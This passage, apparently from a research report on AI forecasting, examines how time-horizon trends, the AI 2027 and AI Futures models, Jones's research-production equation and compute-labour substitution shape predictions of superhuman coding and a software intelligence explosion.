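| 0.9 | 31 months | 38 months | 40 months |
| 0.8 | 19 months | 20 months | 20 months |

Fourteen doublings multiply a horizon by about 16,000, and 30 multiply it by about a billion. When q is 0.9, the larger increase takes only seven months longer than the smaller one, compared with more than five years longer on the exponential trend.

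The starting level and the target affect the date only through n, the number of doublings between them. When q is 0.9, the time left before the limit halves with every 6.6 doublings, or roughly every 100-fold rise in the horizon, so moving a distant target further away barely delays the date. D and q set the limit. Lengthening D from 4 to 6 months moves the limit from 40 months to 60, while keeping D at 4 months and raising q from 0.9 to 0.95 moves it to 80. The choice of equation matters much less for nearby targets. With D at 4 months, three doublings take 11 months when q is 0.9 and 12 months on the exponential.

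This curve is the hyperbola from the toy example, with a D of one year and a q of about 0.895. It has an asymptote because the doublings are assumed to shrink by a constant percentage, which keeps their total time finite. Acceleration alone would not be enough. If the second doubling took half as long as the first, the third took a third as long as the first, and so on, each doubling would be shorter than the last, but the total time would still grow without limit, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. Ord's A log(A) example behaves roughly like this.

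### The AI 2027 model

The best-known forecast of this kind is *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied the scenario *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario in April 2025. In it, AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. *Timelines Forecast* estimates when a company will have a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineers do, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its two models extrapolates METR's time horizons at 80% success.

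The model starts from a horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months. Lifland gave a 45% probability to a constant doubling time, 45% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, and 10% to each taking 10% more. Jurkovic gave the same three cases 50%, 40% and 10%. In the accelerating case, with the central values, the doubling times add up to 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, 45 months after March 2025.

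The two forecasters disagreed about the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's central estimate was 1.5 months of work. Lifland's was 10 years, with an interval from one month to 1,200 years, partly because he thought real work was harder than METR's tasks. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the trend takes about 45 months to reach Jurkovic's threshold and 73 to reach Lifland's. If each doubling is shorter than the last, it takes 29 and 37 months. The factor-of-80 disagreement therefore moves the date by more than two years on the exponential curve but by less than eight months on the accelerating one. Even a horizon of 1,200 years takes only 41 months to reach on the accelerating curve.

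The full model adds time for making the AI fast and cheap, and it speeds up progress as AI takes over more of the research. The AI Futures Project later compared the two curves in this model, using Lifland's median parameters, in a post introducing its newer *AI Futures Model* (2025). The accelerating curve gave January 2027, and the exponential gave September 2028. This 20-month gap is smaller than the 36 months that the trend alone implies, because the assumed research speed-ups roughly halve the time to each date. The speed-ups also make the model's "exponential" accelerate in calendar time.

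### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, derived the limit and objected that it does not depend on the starting horizon at all. titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, cited a test by a Reddit user who had rerun the model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026. The median, which had been in 2027, moved to 2035.

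The peak and the median reacted differently because the model mixes several curves. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. On the exponential, those doublings add 13 years before accounting for any research speed-ups, but on the accelerating curve with Lifland's threshold they add only eight months. The accelerating runs kept the peak where it was, while the other runs moved the median later. The objection therefore applies fully to the accelerating curve but only partly to the whole forecast.

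In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project accepted the algebra but objected to the test. It argued that the difficulty of the next doubling should depend on how capable AI already is. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling, so that doublings still take 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes. With that adjustment, the starting horizon does affect the forecast. If it is 36 doublings below 15 minutes and each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, the first doubling takes 16 years and the asymptote is 163 years away.

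This answers the nanosecond test well, but the date still depends on D and q. The original model drew D from a range and fixed q at 0.9 in every accelerating run, a choice that titotal criticised as arbitrary. Raising q to 0.95 would have moved the asymptote from December 2028 to September 2032. Lifland later gave q a range too.

titotal also drew six curves that someone could defend as fitting METR's data, without endorsing any of them, and read off when each would reach the two forecasters' thresholds.

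| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with research speed-ups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–25 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Accelerating curve without an asymptote | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic curve with a 10-hour ceiling | never | never |

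The choice of threshold moves the date by six months or less on the first two curves, which have an asymptote. The fourth curve also accelerates, but the choice moves its date by two years, as much as on the faster exponential. When titotal fitted the fourth curve and a shrinking-doublings curve to the same data, they fitted about equally well, but by 2030 the fourth curve predicted a horizon of a few months and the shrinking-doublings curve predicted an infinite one.

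The mid-2026 dates have already failed. In November 2026 the best systems had a horizon of around one working week, even at 50% success.

### The same switch in a later model

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the AI 2027 model in December 2025, predicts when an AI will be able to do all of an AI company's coding, a milestone called the *Automated Coder*. Its version of q, the doubling difficulty growth factor, has a median of 0.92 in Lifland's settings and applies to effective compute instead of calendar time. If one doubling of the horizon needs a tenfold increase in effective compute, the next needs 0.92 times as much on a logarithmic scale, or about an 8.3-fold increase. The horizon becomes infinite at a finite level of effective compute, so the date depends on how quickly companies reach that level.

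Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, tried the model with a purely exponential trend and kept his other parameters fixed. The AI Futures Project reported that this delayed the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, in line with the pace since 2024, the forecast moved to 2030, so changing one number undid most of the effect of changing the trend's form.

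Kokotajlo doubted that he should have kept the other parameters fixed when he changed the curve, because the curve affects how he interprets a horizon, and so which horizon he thinks an Automated Coder would need. The required horizon affects the date much more on an exponential curve than on an accelerating one. If the horizon doubles every four months on an exponential curve, lowering the requirement 100-fold brings the date forward by more than two years.

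Thomas Kwa of METR found a larger effect. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, he reports that the doubling difficulty growth factor alone could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate this factor precisely.

Kwa's own model leaves out time horizons and has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It assumes that the share of AI research that AI can do is a logistic function of the logarithm of effective compute. Its median date for AI to do more than 99% of the work is 2032, so a forecast in the early 2030s doesn't require a time horizon that goes to infinity. But the logistic curve is also a choice of equation, and it rules out full automation because it never reaches 100%. The date in Kwa's model depends mainly on how quickly the curve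 rises and how fast research gets harder.

### Must the horizon become infinite?

The AI Futures Project's main reason for preferring an accelerating curve is an argument about where the trend must end. METR's 2025 paper made a short version of the argument, and the AI Futures Project develops it in its reply to titotal. It has three premises:

1. Some future AI will be better than human experts at coding tasks of every length.
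2. That AI will succeed often enough at every length to have no finite time horizon.
3. Companies will reach that AI at a finite level of effective compute.

If all three are true, the horizon must go to infinity at a finite level of effective compute. Exponential growth never does this, so the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

The first premise follows if people are not close to the limit of coding ability, which seems likely. The second is harder to defend, because a time horizon depends on an AI's absolute success rate, not on whether it beats people. Lifland and Jurkovic raised this problem themselves in a 2025 footnote. They doubted that horizons would ever become infinite, since an AI's success rate might keep falling as tasks get longer, as it does for people.

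The AI Futures Project now considers an infinite horizon more likely than not, partly because of how it defines success. The AI has to finish a task at least as quickly as a typical engineer at the company would, using no more than its share of the company's computing power, so longer tasks come with more time and computing power. The group describes three ways a superhuman AI's success rate could change as tasks get longer. It could rise, or it could fall but level off above 80%, and in both cases the 80% horizon is infinite. It could also eventually fall below 80%, which would make the horizon finite, though perhaps enormous. The group thinks this last case is less likely but does not dismiss it.

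Lifland tests the premise by imagining human coders who work 100 times faster, so they can make 100 attempts in the time allowed for one. If the attempts are independent and the coders can recognise a correct solution, a 1.6% success rate per attempt gives them an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. At a million times normal speed, a rate of 1.6 successes per million attempts would give them the same chance.

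Whether the resulting horizon is infinite depends on how success at normal speed changes for very long tasks. Suppose that success rate follows METR's curve, with a 50% horizon of 100 hours and a slope of 0.6, as in the earlier example. The chance per attempt then falls to 1.6% for tasks of about 48 working years, so the 100-times-faster coders have a finite 80% horizon of 48 years. For the million-times-faster coders, the 80% horizon is more than 200 million years. An exponential trend that doubles every 3.6 months would grow from four hours to 200 million years in about 11 years. On these assumptions, an AI could far surpass human coders without its time horizon ever growing faster than exponentially.

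A reader with a background in physics made a similar objection in the comments on the AI Futures Project's post. A software engineer might do the equivalent of ten uninterrupted years of engineering in a career, so an AI that reliably completes 200-year tasks is already superhuman. Chess programs kept improving at a steady rate after they passed the best players, and their ratings are still finite.

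Kokotajlo answered with a toy model in which performance rises in a straight line with the time spent on a task. The AI starts ahead because it knows more, but people gain more from each extra hour and eventually overtake it. The AI's horizon is the task length at which people overtake it, and it equals the AI's head start divided by the difference between the two slopes. Once the AI's slope matches the human slope, people never overtake it and the horizon is infinite.

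The toy model shows how a finite improvement can produce an infinite horizon, but the trend need not accelerate all the way there. With a constant head start, if the difference in slopes shrinks by an equal amount each year, the horizon reaches infinity at a definite date, and each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the difference halves each year instead, the horizon doubles every year and never becomes infinite. Kokotajlo agreed that an exponential with a lower threshold for the Automated Coder was a reasonable alternative, and noted that users can set the model's growth factor to 1 to get it.

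Kokotajlo's toy model uses the human-relative horizon, not METR's fixed success rate. The AI Futures Project accepts that the conclusion depends on how the horizon is defined. If it measured a task's intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps the task takes, some tasks would presumably remain too hard for any AI. The group says it has not found a precise version of that definition, and that METR's method, which relies on human completion times, may not match it.

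### When the bend begins

Even if the horizon must become infinite, that doesn't determine when the doublings start to get shorter. Suppose the first ten doublings take four months each, and each later one takes 0.9 times as long as the one before it (q = 0.9). The asymptote is then 76 months away, rather than the 40 it would be if the doublings shortened from the start. A target 14 doublings away takes 52 months, close to the exponential's 56. A forecaster could therefore accept the infinite-horizon argument and still use an exponential for the next few years.

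The AI Futures Project concedes that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the asymptote, but thinks such an abrupt change is unlikely. It expects the curve to bend earlier because long tasks depend on the same skills, such as planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may require many separate pieces of knowledge, but an AI that can do a 1,000-year task should need few new skills for a 2,000-year one.

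titotal doubts that this holds for language models, which have far more examples of short tasks to learn from. An amateur might get through a week-long job by following tutorials, but a year-long one takes someone with years of experience. With a q of 0.9, moving from a one-month to a two-month horizon is supposed to be about 60% as hard as moving from one day to two. titotal wanted evidence for a claim this specific.

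Lifland's evidence is mostly his own experience of programming. He expects substantial acceleration to start when horizons reach weeks to months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts the start earlier. Its author thinks accelerating growth in 50% horizons is already well under way.

To set q for the newer model, Lifland first estimated how hard various jumps in horizon would be, then calculated the q his estimates implied. Comparing the jump from one to four hours with the jump from one to four weeks gave a q of about 0.93, while comparing the jump from one to four weeks with the jump from one to four years gave about 0.7. The model assumes q is constant, so by his own estimates its curve accelerates too much at short horizons compared with long ones. He tried other functions but found none that was similarly simple and matched his intuitions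 better. He kept a median of 0.92, partly because a q of 0.7 would fit the past trend badly.

These estimates are better than nothing, but they leave a wide range of dates open. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 episode of the AXRP podcast, Lifland said it was "very hard to set the shape of the superexponential". The host, Daniel Filan, asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past equally well and put the asymptote in 2045. Lifland replied that forecasters would have to rely on intuition until they had a trend with more agreement about how to extrapolate it.

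## How does the equation for research progress decide whether AI improvement explodes?

Lifland's accelerating trend rests largely on his intuition about how hard long tasks are. Other forecasters try to derive acceleration from its cause. They write an equation for how quickly research produces new ideas, assume AI does the research, and calculate whether each improvement comes sooner than the last. If AI progress keeps accelerating while physical computing power stays fixed, they call it a *software intelligence explosion*. In the usual version of the equation, whether this happens depends on which of two exponents is larger.

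### Jones's equation

The equation comes from economics. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that earlier theories of growth conflicted with the record of industrialised countries, because they implied that a larger research effort would bring faster growth. In the notation that Ord uses, Jones's alternative is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology, or the stock of ideas behind it.
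- L is the amount of research labour, such as the number of researchers.
- δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- λ measures how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and need more coordination.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers achieve half the percentage growth once A is four times as high.

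AI research also has ideas that can be found only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) mentions removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

Paul Romer's 1990 growth theory is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0. A fixed number of researchers then produces exponential growth forever, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate. With any β above 0, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth, and A grows exponentially only if the number of researchers does too. A's long-run growth rate is then λ/β times the growth rate of the number of researchers. Economists call a model with β above 0 a *semi-endogenous growth model*, because research drives growth inside the model but the long-run rate depends on something outside it, such as population growth.

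### When AI supplies the researchers

A better medicine or a better crop does not add many researchers to its field. Better AI software might. Suppose that AI does all the research and that A measures how efficiently software uses computing power. With a fixed amount of computing power C, doubling A lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

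dA/dt = δC^λ A^λ A^(1−β) = kA^r

where k = δC^λ and r = 1 + λ − β. This is the general growth equation from the start of this report, but r now depends on two facts about research. It is above 1 when λ is larger than β, which means that the extra labour from better software outweighs the growing difficulty of improving it.

Here r always means this exponent. Many authors use the same letter for the ratio λ/β. The ratio is above 1 exactly when the exponent is, but the two usually differ. For example, if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the exponent is 1.25 and the ratio is 2.

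The table shows what the equation gives when A starts at 1 and k is 1 a year.

| Year | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 22,000 | infinity |

After one year, the three values are within about 10% of one another. They diverge later because each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last when r is 0.9 and about 7% less time when r is 1.1.

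None of the columns levels off, and none would with any other value of r. As Ord points out, diminishing returns in this equation can slow A's growth but never stop it, which is a by-product of using powers. A forecaster who thinks AI software has a ceiling has to add one separately.

### What the data say about λ and β

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) has the most detailed estimates. It fits Jones's equation to US economic productivity, the chess program Stockfish and four other kinds of software. These include SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of simple constraints. In the table, ± marks a standard error and brackets show a 90% interval. The last column gives r, calculated from the central values.

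| Field | λ | β | λ/β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity | 1.33 ± 0.82 | 5.42 ± 2.51 | 0.25 | −3.09 |
| Stockfish | 0.39 ± 0.08 | 0.48 ± 0.07 | 0.83 ± 0.15 | 0.92 |
| Computer vision | 1.41 (0.29–6.02) | 0.99 (0.22–4.05) | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) | 1.43 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.48 (0.27–6.65) | 1.02 (0.21–3.91) | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) | 1.46 |
| SAT solvers | 2.14 (0.39–11.31) | 0.65 (0.14–2.89) | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) | 2.50 |
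| Linear programming | 1.26 (0.22–5.77) | 1.29 (0.25–4.95) | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) | 0.97 |

Only the SAT solvers have an interval for λ/β entirely above 1. Linear programming is so close to this threshold that the median of λ/β falls on one side and the ratio of the medians, which can differ from it, falls on the other.

The estimates in the last four rows are also based on very little data. For each of these fields, Erdil and colleagues had one average rate of progress, such as a doubling of efficiency every nine months in computer vision from 2012 to 2022. They measured research effort by counting the people who published papers. Much of the rest of each estimate comes from the range of values they assumed at the start.

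US productivity data cover 67 years, but research effort and productivity rose almost in step over that period, with a correlation of 0.974. This makes it impossible to tell from the data how much of the growth to attribute to λ and how much to β. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 67 observations are worth only about three for separating the two. They could not even reject the hypothesis that measured research effort had no effect on productivity.

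This weakens a well-known finding from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Bloom, Jones and colleagues showed that research effort has risen in many fields while growth per researcher has fallen. They put β at about 3.1 for the US economy, assuming λ is 1. In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find* (2022), Alston and Pardey accept that the number of researchers has risen faster than productivity, but deny that such models can show ideas becoming harder to find.

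Stockfish has the best data, with 255 measurements of its strength and a daily count of the tests its developers ran, but the estimate depends heavily on the method. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual shortcut of comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research inputs have grown. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, so the shortcut gives a λ/β of 2.4, well above the threshold for an explosion. Fitting the whole equation to the same data gives 0.83. The shortcut works only when both growth rates have become steady, and Stockfish's had not. For example, its efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added a neural network.

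In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Epoch AI researchers Ho and Whitfill estimated λ/β for language models using two measures of research effort. Counting published papers gave a central estimate above 1. The other measure was OpenAI's inputs after ChatGPT came out in 2022. OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency in the field grew about threefold. With two-thirds of the weight on computing power, these figures give a ratio of 0.96. If efficiency had grown 3.2-fold a year, the ratio would have been above 1.

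This calculation uses the same shortcut that was wrong by a factor of three for Stockfish. It also leaves out research done outside OpenAI, although OpenAI builds on academic work. Ho and Whitfill suspect that this wider research effort has grown more slowly than OpenAI's, which would make the true ratio higher. Their estimates fall again if research also needs computing power for experiments, which the equation above ignores.

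Even a reliable estimate of λ/β would not give the speed of an explosion. When research effort and software both grow exponentially, we can estimate only the ratio from the data, but r depends on the individual values of λ and β. Suppose λ/β is 1.5 and k is 1 per year. If β is 0.1, r is 1.05 and the asymptote is 20 years away. If β is 1, r is 1.5 and the asymptote is two years away. Ho and Whitfill consider some of the separate estimates of λ and β unrealistic, because a λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress.

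Software progress could also explode with a ratio below 1 if progress in other fields sped it up. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors in which advances in one raise productivity in the others and higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in the other sectors produced a singularity within six years. The outcome still depends on whether feedback outweighs diminishing returns, but this model has more parameters to estimate.

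### Between exponential and singular growth

Under the power law, dA/dt = kA^r, all superexponential growth is singular, meaning that A reaches infinity in finite time. Under Ord's more general equation, dA/dt = f(A), growth is singular only if the integral of 1/f(A) is finite, which he calls the blow-up condition. For f(A) = A^1.1 starting from A = 1, the integral is 10, so the last column of the growth table reaches infinity in year 10.

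Ord lists the growth that various choices of f(A) produce. In this selection, T is the date of the asymptote.

| f(A) | How A grows | Asymptote? |
|---|---|---|
| √A | as t² | no |
| A | exponentially | no |
| A log(A) | as an exponential of an exponential | no |
| A log(A) log(log(A)) | as a triple exponential | no |
| A log(A)² | as e^(1/(T − t)) | yes |
| A² | as 1/(T − t) | yes |
| e^A | as −log(T − t) | yes |

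An asymptote is a poor guide to how fast A grows before it. If A grows at a rate of k × A log(A), with k at 1 a year and A starting at 2.7 (the number e, so that its logarithm is 1), it passes 10^100 after about 5.4 years. If the rate is k × A^1.1 instead, A has reached only about 27,000 by then, although it goes to infinity less than four years later. For most practical purposes, growth under the A log(A) equation would be more explosive.

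The blow-up condition also depends on how f(A) behaves as A goes to infinity, so measurements over a limited range can't show whether the condition holds. Ord's example is a capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Someone who knew only the power law would conclude that the capability would become infinite in finite time. But if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the capability grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and never becomes infinite. Ord still treats accelerating returns over some range as limited evidence for an explosion.

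The knife-edge argument against exactly exponential growth also depends on the power law. When AI supplies the labour, r is exactly 1 only if λ equals β, and there is no obvious reason why they should be equal. Ord replies that this result comes mostly from the assumed form of the model, and Jones's model illustrates the point. It has the same equation, but its researchers are people whose number is assumed to grow exponentially. A then settles into exponential growth for every positive λ and β. Exponential growth requires λ to equal β only after the modeller fixes computing power and sets L = CA.

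A forecaster can think r is very unlikely to be exactly 1 and still expect a decade of nearly exponential growth. With the same starting values as before, an r of 0.99 gives about 13,800 in year 10 and an r of 1.01 gives about 37,600, compared with 22,000 when r is exactly 1.

### A feedback loop takes time

In all these equations, a rise in A speeds up research at once. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a better system before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*, and argues that this time determines whether singular growth is possible.

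Suppose the loop takes exactly a year, and each trip adds A^1.1 to A. Starting from 1, A is 2 after one year, 47 after five and about 7,900 after ten, when the continuous version reaches infinity. Growth is still superexponential, but a finite number of finite steps can't add up to infinity. Ord shows that the same holds for any f(A). With a fixed generation time, superexponential growth never has an asymptote, whereas in continuous equations it avoids one only in a narrow range of cases.

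Singular growth becomes possible again if the generation time shrinks. Write T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on for the lengths of successive generations. Ord proves that A goes to infinity at a finite date exactly when two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the philosopher's paradox about fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time.
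2. A grows without limit as the number of generations increases.

Generations that last 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on meet the Zeno condition because they add up to one year, but generations that last 1, 1/2, 1/3 of a year and so on don't, because their total grows without limit. If the condition isn't met, larger gains per generation can't make up for it.

Ord illustrates this with two imaginary systems. In the first, the nth generation takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. This system has no asymptote. In the second, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A, yet this system has an asymptote. If A starts at 1 in both, the first passes 10^600 in just over two years, while the second reaches about 11.5 after ten years and goes to infinity after about 101 years. Ord's theorem therefore helps identify which equations can be taken literally, but it is a poor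 guide to which kind of AI progress would be more dangerous.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described one way that each generation could take less time than the last. He imagined AI researchers running on the computers they were improving. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the researchers then think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then half a year, and so on, with a singularity after four years. This toy model ignores the growing difficulty of making better chips. More recently, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson suggested that AI systems could keep shortening the time needed to train their successors.

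Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and finding a better way to train a model takes months. An AI could take only seconds to rewrite the software that connects it to its tools, but this would improve only a small part of what makes an AI capable, so the gains would probably run out quickly. If the generation time reaches a floor and each generation still improves A by the same percentage, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed. Ord therefore thinks an explosion might go through several phases: exponential growth at human speed, superexponential growth as generations shorten, faster exponential growth and finally a plateau.

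The argument needs only a delay, not discrete steps, so it holds even though AI companies make many small, overlapping changes and don't wait for a complete new generation before using an improvement. If today's rate of progress depends on the level of A some fixed time ago, that level was finite, so the rate is finite too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also builds a delay into its feedback. In its model, progress starts to feed on itself when an improvement in AI's research ability brings enough extra research to outweigh the rising difficulty, and this point isn't tied to a particular level of intelligence. A survey of the field, *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), cautions that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily shorten the next.

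The argument also applies to the time-horizon forecasts in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Doubling times can keep shrinking at that rate only if generation times go to zero. If generation times have a minimum, the curve must eventually bend away from its asymptote, though this may happen only after AI has passed every milestone of interest.

Jones's equation also lets enough researchers produce any amount of progress immediately, because L^λ has no upper limit. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many excellent researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. They describe an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current quality of the software limits the progress that extra research effort can produce. Trammell's alternative avoids this problem, but its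 parameters are harder to estimate.

Progress could still be fast under these limits. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and the shape of the curve never changed, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

### What a singular equation is good for

If there is a minimum generation time and a limit to how good software can get, the power law with r above 1 is eventually wrong. Its defenders only need it to hold for a while, and Ord points out that this period can be short and still cover a huge range of capability. The test of the equation is whether it predicts progress in that period better than equally simple alternatives and explains why progress is speeding up.

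In the toy example, multiplying the right-hand side of the r = 1.1 equation by (1 − A/1,000,000) gives its curve a ceiling of a million. The pure hyperbola, which has no ceiling, reaches 100,000 after 6.8 years. The curve with the ceiling is then only about 10% lower, while an exponential with the same initial growth rate is at about 930. For nearly seven years and a roughly 100,000-fold increase, the hyperbola therefore approximates the curve with the ceiling far better than the exponential does. About three years later, the hyperbola reaches infinity, while the curve with the ceiling is just under a million.

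This defence depends on knowing where the ceiling is, which is its weak point. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* makes the distance to the limits of software one of its model's three main parameters. As software approaches those limits, the returns to research fall and progress slows. In such a model, r in effect falls over time, so an estimate from past data describes only the period the data cover.

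### Two models of takeoff

The AI Futures Project has built two models of *takeoff*, the period between an AI that can do a company's coding and one far more capable than human experts. Both track how many times faster AI makes software research and whether each doubling of this speed-up takes more or less time than the last.

In Jones's equation, if AI does all the research, research speed is proportional to A^λ, so doubling the speed means multiplying A by 2^(1/λ). A's growth rate is kA^(λ−β), so each doubling of research speed takes 2^(β/λ − 1) times as long as the one before. If ideas never get harder to find, β is 0 and each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's example. If β equals λ, every doubling takes the same time.

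The takeoff model behind *AI 2027* used a parameter that plays the role of λ/β. Its builders estimated how long human researchers alone would need to get from each AI milestone to the next, and crudely inferred the parameter from the first estimate. They used 2.77 in one part of the model and 1.56 in another, which makes each doubling take between 0.64 and 0.78 times as long as the one before.

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 focuses on *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. It combines three estimates: how much more the best human researchers get out of each experiment than typical researchers do, how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's median settings, the formula gives 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), or about 1.2, which means each doubling would take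 about 20% longer than the last if only taste were improving.

If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, five doublings take about 17 months and ten take about 19 months. With a ratio of 1.2, five take about 45 months and ten take about 13 years.

The 20% is a median, and the simulations vary widely around it. In 38% of them, each doubling takes less time than the last, and in 17% the doubling times shrink at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* model. The median is also close to the threshold, since lowering 0.315 by a little over a fifth would make the doublings accelerate.

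The two ratios measure slightly different things. The older one covers all software research, with computing power held fixed. The newer one covers only taste, but the full newer model also includes growing computing power and better automated coding, both of which speed up takeoff. This is why the newer model gives a 38% chance (the same figure by coincidence) of a takeoff as fast as the older model's median, even though only 17% of its runs have doublings that shrink as sharply.

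The new structure explains only part of the change, since the formula for the doublings has the same shape in both models. The AI Futures Project traces most of the difference to its new estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. It based that estimate on how fast AI systems have passed through the human range on other measures. The redesign mattered because it changed which number the forecasters had to estimate, and so which evidence they looked for.

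The *AI 2027* timelines model, which forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. This is equivalent to setting β to 0 in Jones's equation. The AI Futures Project says it had not realised it was making this structural assumption. Correcting it, and lowering the estimates of how much early AI systems speed up research, moved the forecast about two years later.

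Kokotajlo trusts the new model less on takeoff than on timelines, and did not expect much new evidence on takeoff during 2026. He wrote that disputes about how to model takeoff matter more at this stage than evidence about the parameters.

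## Can more AI researchers make up for limited computing power?

In Jones's equation, researchers are the only input to research. AI research also needs experiments, which run on computing power, or *compute*. If AI learned to do all of a company's research while its stock of chips stayed the same, the company could add researchers much more easily than experiments. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that one leading company's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. How much a thousandfold larger workforce would speed up progress depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments.

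### The CES function

Economists use the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, to measure how easily researchers can replace compute. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

A *CES function* (for constant elasticity of substitution) is a production equation in which σ is the same at every mix of inputs:

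F = [αC^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here F is research effort, C is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The number ρ is another way of writing σ, since σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Three special cases have names:

- **Perfect complements.** As ρ falls towards minus infinity, σ goes to 0 and F becomes the smaller of C and L. Extra researchers with nothing to run their experiments on add nothing.
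- **Cobb-Douglas.** As ρ approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and F becomes C^α L^(1−α). Each doubling of labour then raises research effort by the same percentage, however scarce compute is.
- **Perfect substitutes.** When ρ is 1, σ is infinite and F is αC + (1 − α)L. Researchers could do without experiments altogether.

If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so F approaches α^(1/ρ) × C. No amount of labour can take research effort above this ceiling. If ρ is 0 or higher, there is no ceiling.

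In the table, all inputs have equal weights and start at one unit, and only labour increases. If λ in Jones's equation is 1, each entry is also the factor by which research speeds up.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.33 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 2.9 | 13 | 34 | 102 |
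| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 3.6 | 96 | about 5,000 | none |

Apart from the top row, the results for ten times the labour are fairly close together. For 100,000 times the labour, they differ by a factor of about 900.

The ceiling also depends on the weight α. If compute has a weight of two-thirds instead of a half, the ceiling at a ρ of −0.2 falls from 32 to 7.6.

### What a ceiling does to the feedback loop

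To see whether AI progress could still explode, put F in place of L in Jones's equation:

dA/dt = δF^λ A^(1−β)

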